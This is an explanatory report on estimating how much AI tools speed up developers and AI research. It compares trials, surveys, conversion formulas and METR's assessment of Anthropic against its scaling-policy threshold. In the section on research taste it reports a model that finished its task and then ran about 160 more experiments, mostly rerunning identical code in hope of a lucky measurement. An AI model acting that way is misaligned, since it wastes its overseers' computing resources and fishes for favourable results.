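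| METR's second trial, returning developers | 10 open-source developers | From August 2025 | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| Same trial, new developers | 47 open-source developers | From August 2025 | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| Anthropic, chat logs | Users in 100,000 chats | Published November 2025 | Estimated time on requests to Claude | about 5 |
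| METR, transcripts | 7 technical staff | January 2026 | Estimated time on work with Claude Code | 1.5–13 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey | 16 staff | Published February 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 2.5 (mean), 2 (median) |
| METR, worker survey | 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 (median) |
| Same survey | The same 349 | February–April 2026 | Self-reported value | 1.4–2 (medians) |
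| Anthropic's Mythos Preview poll | 130 staff | Published April 2026 | Self-reported productivity | about 4 (geometric mean) |

The two trials are the easiest to compare because they used almost the same method and shared ten developers. The change from 0.84 to 1.22 probably reflects better AI, but the size of the change is uncertain because six of the original developers didn't return and those who did could withhold tasks from the study.

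METR's transcript factors and the 3x speed figure from its survey are roughly comparable too, since both estimate how long people's current work would take without AI. Anthropic's 4x may also be comparable, depending on how its staff understood the question. However, the survey figures cover all of a person's work, while the transcripts cover only the part done with Claude Code.

Speedup estimates from logs and surveys agree reasonably well, but this is weaker support than it looks, because both depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. If people and LLM judges both overestimate how long it takes to write code by hand, the two estimates will be similar but too high. When METR asked staff about particular days, the staff reported lower speedups than those estimated from the transcripts.

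Developers in the first trial overestimated their speedup factor by a factor of 1.5, so a crude correction for self-reports is to divide them by 1.5, which would turn the survey's 3x into 2x. I would not rely on this for current tools, because the trial's 16 developers used AI mainly through a code editor in 2025, and someone managing five agents in 2026 may make different mistakes.

Although self-reported, the value figures of 1.4x to 2x are probably the best guide to how much more technical workers were getting done in early 2026, because they account for the extra low-value work that AI encourages. Anthropic's factor of 5 isn't comparable with the whole-job figures because it covers only the requests people chose to bring to Claude.

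Some surveys measure how much work people think AI can do, rather than how much time it saves. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes an Anthropic survey of roughly 9,700 users, a third of whom thought AI could be used for 30% to 60% of their tasks. If AI halved the time for 45% of someone's work, the midpoint of that range, the overall speedup factor would be only 1.3. If it did that work instantly, the factor would be 1.8.

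### The missing test

No published study appears to have used the log method and a randomised trial on the same people and tasks. Such a study could separate errors in the judge's estimates from differences in the tasks, which the existing figures combine.

A trial like METR's second one could test these estimates with only a few additions. Developers would save their agent transcripts on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, and an LLM judge would estimate how long each task would have taken without it. Because METR assigns tasks at random, an accurate judge's average should be close to the average time developers record on tasks they do without AI. If the judge's average were six hours and the recorded average four, the judge would be overestimating by about 50%. Researchers could separately check the time spent with AI by comparing the ten-minute windows from the transcripts with a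 screen recording or a careful time diary.

Experiments would still have to stop developers from holding back tasks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same set of tasks. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and METR would need more people to detect the same effect.

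None of these designs would measure value, since a trial can measure how long it takes to build a dashboard but not whether anyone needed it. To measure value, METR suggests asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then actually taking it away from some of them. In METR's survey, where the question was only hypothetical, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI.

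## From faster researchers to faster research

If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive, the company's models will probably improve less than twice as fast. Researcher uplift is only one input to *research acceleration*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress. Acceleration also depends on computing power, which companies need to test ideas and train the finished models.

### Why research speeds up less than researchers

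Suppose a researcher spends two days writing an experiment, three days waiting for it to run and one day analysing the results. If AI makes the researcher four times as fast at writing and analysis, the six days become 3.75, so the cycle is only 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could spend the wait preparing more experiments, but those also need computers, and the company's may already be in use.

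OpenAI seems to reuse freed computing power quickly, apparently because its researchers have other experiments waiting. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

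Faster researchers can still get more out of the same computers. They might catch a bug before a run, test an idea on a smaller model, or stop a hopeless experiment early. So a shortage of computing power reduces the gain, but it's hard to say by how much.

AI may also help less with choosing what to try. When OpenAI sorted its research agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, 18 staff listed the model's weaknesses compared with a human researcher, including taste, verifying results and managing a vague task for a week. Anthropic also describes a session in which the model finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments. Most of these wasted computing power by rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

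### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The size of the gap between uplift and acceleration matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold on acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of the threshold as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
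- This is plausibly because AI is automating the research, rather than because computing power or other inputs are growing faster.

Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop. That explains the second condition, since a company could also double its pace by hiring more people or buying more computers. Anthropic doesn't count a doubling of researchers' productivity. It expects that productivity would have to far more than double to double the rate of progress, because computing power wouldn't grow to match and further improvements get harder to find.

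The second condition leaves a lot to judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend in capabilities but attributed this to causes other than AI help. It concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. Its main reason was that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones.

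That reasoning could miss a large acceleration from AI that replaces nobody. METR (2026) had objected in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Redwood Research criticises a different argument in the system card, that any AI-caused jump would implicate the earlier models that helped with the research and not Mythos Preview itself. As Redwood's essay says, this seems backward, because if weaker models can accelerate research a lot, a stronger one should accelerate it more.

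### A formula for the conversion

Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple conversion in Redwood Research's April essay on the fourfold staff poll:

pace of algorithmic research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Algorithmic research means finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. Its two inputs, researcher speed and computing power for experiments, are expressed as multiples of their levels without AI help. Their exponents, 0.55 and 0.45, add up to 1, so quadrupling both inputs would make the research go four times as fast. If only the researchers become four times as fast, computing power stays at 1 and the research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

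Companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't directly change how quickly computing power grows. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Overall progress is then (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

He is unsure about the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for researchers' work somewhat plausible. That makes a big difference:

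| Exponent on researcher uplift | Algorithmic research with 4x uplift | Overall progress with 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

A true fourfold uplift in researcher productivity would cross the policy's doubling threshold if the exponent were 0.7, but fall far short if it were 0.3. Nobody has measured the exponent, so even a perfect estimate of researcher uplift would not settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

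The result also depends on the form of the equation. Multiplying powers together assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers' work and computing power. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, a fourfold uplift would make algorithmic research 1.7 times as fast, and no uplift could make it more than 2.2 times as fast. Overall progress would then stay below 1.9 times its old pace. Greenblatt thinks his version is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

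With his own guess of a 1.55x uplift, the formula gives an 18% acceleration in overall progress, in line with Dario Amodei's estimate of 15% to 20%.

Anthropic's system card has a much more demanding conversion. In the passage that Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, which would be 40x if it observed 4x. By Greenblatt's formula, a 40x uplift would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast, and the exponent would have to be about 0.25 to produce only a doubling.

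Anthropic's statement is easier to defend if staff overestimated their uplift. Ten times 1.55 is 15.5, and an uplift of that size would double progress if the exponent were 0.33, which is within Greenblatt's range. But then the 4x isn't researcher uplift, and it's unclear what "ten times" refers to. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it. Greenblatt also thinks a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a required uplift of around 8x.

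### Working from the amount of code

Kwa's July 2026 estimate starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, and assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. At an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding, and half is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

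The result hardly depends on the elasticity, whereas Anthropic's total for the economy depends on it heavily. This is because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, which already reflects how they responded to faster coding:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
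| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will move their time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding extremely fast, which would free up many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code. The two effects nearly cancel, but Kwa notes that this is partly luck, because the cancellation works best when output has risen about 7.4 times.

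Anthropic could easily narrow this down by reporting how much time its researchers now spend on code. The data already rule out an elasticity of zero. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double their output of both, because it would free only the half of their time that they had spent on code.

#### Wordier and less useful code

The bigger problem is whether eight times as many lines amounts to eight times as much coding work. Kwa considers several corrections:

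- **AI may speed up important code less.** Researchers can let an agent write a plotting script, but they will check changes to a training run carefully. If AI's effect on high-stakes code is much smaller, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.
- **AI may use more lines for the same function.** In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's central figure, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing by it turns the eightfold increase into 4.4 and, combined with the previous correction, gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.
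- **Some of the code may be barely useful.** Kwa gives no corrected figure for this.

Wordier code probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Wordiness could explain that later rise only if newer models wrote much wordier code than the previous ones, and Kwa's impression is that they didn't.

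The concern that the extra code may be barely useful is harder to dismiss. If half of the new total were worthless, the eightfold increase would become fourfold and the uplift would drop from 2.83 to 2. If the remaining code were also 1.83 times as wordy, the uplift would drop to about 1.5. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 would require very large effects of this kind, and settles on about 2.5x. But he has no direct evidence of how useful the extra code was, and Anthropic's internal data might provide some.

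AI probably helps with more than code, which would raise the estimate. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected uplift would increase from 2.83 to 3.22.

#### From uplift to progress

Putting an uplift of 2.83x into Greenblatt's formula gives 1.77x, which Kwa treats as the overall speedup of research and development. By the same calculation, he estimates that Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of progress, requires an uplift of 3.52x. He leaves out Greenblatt's second step, which converts the research speedup into a speedup of overall progress in capabilities, the measure used in Anthropic's policy. If a third of that progress comes from larger training runs, the speedup falls to 1.51x and the required uplift rises to 5.3x.

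With an exponent of 0.55 and both steps, the estimates so far convert as follows:

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Algorithmic research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa, corrected for wordier code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.27–1.33 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Kwa, uncorrected | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's staff poll, if taken literally | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

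None of these reaches a doubling. The conversion also narrows the spread between estimates. The highest uplift is 2.6 times the lowest, but the highest figure for overall progress is only 1.5 times the lowest.

An acceleration below the threshold could still be worrying, because the policy doesn't count faster progress from additional computing power. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. By the formula, tripling it adds as much to research as making everything 1.6 times as fast. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52x, the effort going into algorithmic research would be 5.1 times as large. Some of that increase would only keep progress at its usual rate, because new ideas get harder to find.

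### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a top-down study. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

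The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes many internal benchmarks. Anthropic explained in April that it divides the index's recent growth in points per year by the rate in an earlier period.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

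The estimated acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

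#### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, as Cotra notes, so outsiders can't check the step that matters most for the policy's second condition.

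They might want to, because the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 was just as large and came well before today's coding agents. METR had access to far more than the curve, but readers of the public version have only that and METR's word.

If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then AI raised the pace by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which makes progress 1.72 times as fast as it would otherwise have been at the old rate. Running Greenblatt's formula backwards gives the researcher uplift this would require:

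| Growth in scores compared with before | Part due to AI, at 80% | Researcher uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 | 8.7 |

The main estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and well above Kwa's 2.5x. But the lower rows fit Kwa's figure, or even Redwood Research's 1.55x, just as well.

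Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gets a larger number. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Weighting researchers' work and computing power equally, she squares this to get an uplift of 4x to 9x. She then raises it to perhaps 10x, because a company that has been moving faster for several months has used up easy ideas faster and needs a growing uplift to keep its pace. She says this is very uncertain. It is close to the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic staff have informally reported with internal models, though such reports have the weaknesses of any survey of this kind.

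Greenblatt's formula omits diminishing returns and gives only the pace at one moment. A 3.8x uplift might be enough to speed up progress for a month but not for a year, so the figures in the table are probably too low for an acceleration that METR measured over twelve months.

#### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra thinks so, based on METR's assessment and her reading of the policy. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

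METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, a change from April, when Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be below it.

Anthropic's public and private statements about the speedup from AI differed in August. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reported a significant speedup of less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the version METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and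 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The details of the baseline matter more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is negligible given how uncertain these estimates are. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, while METR's index figure uses the average over 19 months. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace for part of that period, the ratio under the policy is lower than 1.9. But researchers were already getting some help from AI by 2025, which would make the ratio too small.

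The answer also depends on how to read "plausibly". If AI has to account for the whole doubling, 1.72 isn't enough. If the pace only has to double, with AI as a plausible main cause, METR's best estimate is close to a doubling and the interval around it extends well past that.

### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI publishes several measures of its own research, which it grouped in November into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs have grown sharply. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were spending up to $23,000 a day by November. But spending measures only how much AI a company uses, and it rises even when an agent reruns the same test 160 times.

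Measures of activity have the same weakness. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot in that time, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. It also says that code and experiments are easier to count than to interpret, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as those counts.

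Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. These changes don't give a speedup factor, but they suggest that agents have taken over work that used to hold up experiments, and in some cases freed the people who provided the help.

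Only one of the outputs OpenAI lists, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, measures the models themselves. The others, lines of code and experiments, are closer to what Kwa used for Anthropic. Converting them into research acceleration would require the same assumptions about time shares and usefulness.

Even with a capability index, an uplift of 1.55x would be hard to detect from a few model releases, because it would speed up progress by only 18%.

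### What agreement would show

The bottom-up and top-down results for Anthropic look fairly consistent. Kwa's figures imply that overall progress was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast in the second quarter of 2026, and METR's imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast over the year to October. AI tools improved in between, and Kwa counts only coding agents, so one would expect METR's figure to be higher.

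This agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates have wide margins of error and nobody knows the exponent that converts one to the other. An uplift of 2x with an exponent of 0.7 makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, and so does an uplift of 5x with an exponent of 0.3. Even if top-down evidence established the 1.4 exactly, it couldn't show whether researchers were working twice or five times as fast. A lucky pair of errors, such as counting worthless code while underestimating how much computing power matters, would also produce agreement.

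Forecasts are a slightly harder test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR's main estimate is right, either researchers got more uplift than he expected or uplift translates into progress better than his formula implies. If the true acceleration is closer to the bottom of METR's range, his forecast may have been about right.

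Agreement would be even weaker evidence that time estimates from logs are accurate. Suppose an LLM judge estimates that AI makes coding five times as fast, and coding took up half of researchers' time before AI. At an elasticity of 1, researcher uplift is 2.2 and overall progress is 1.37 times as fast. If the judge's estimates of time without AI are twice the true values, the true speedup on coding is 2.5, the uplift is 1.6 and overall progress is 1.19 times as fast. METR's confidence interval for the change in Anthropic's pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8, without adjusting for causes other than AI. An error that doubles every time savings factor is therefore too small to show up in a capability index.

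A company could learn more by changing one input at a time. It could give some research teams a new agent a few weeks early and give other teams extra computing power. It could then compare how much each group improves a model, with a fixed budget for the final training run. This would test the exponent directly, which neither logs nor capability trends can do. The comparison would be rough because teams work on different problems and share their findings, and companies may not want to hold back a useful tool. But such changes sometimes happen anyway, as with the restrictions on Astra at OpenAI, and a company could get part of the answer by recording research results before and after them.
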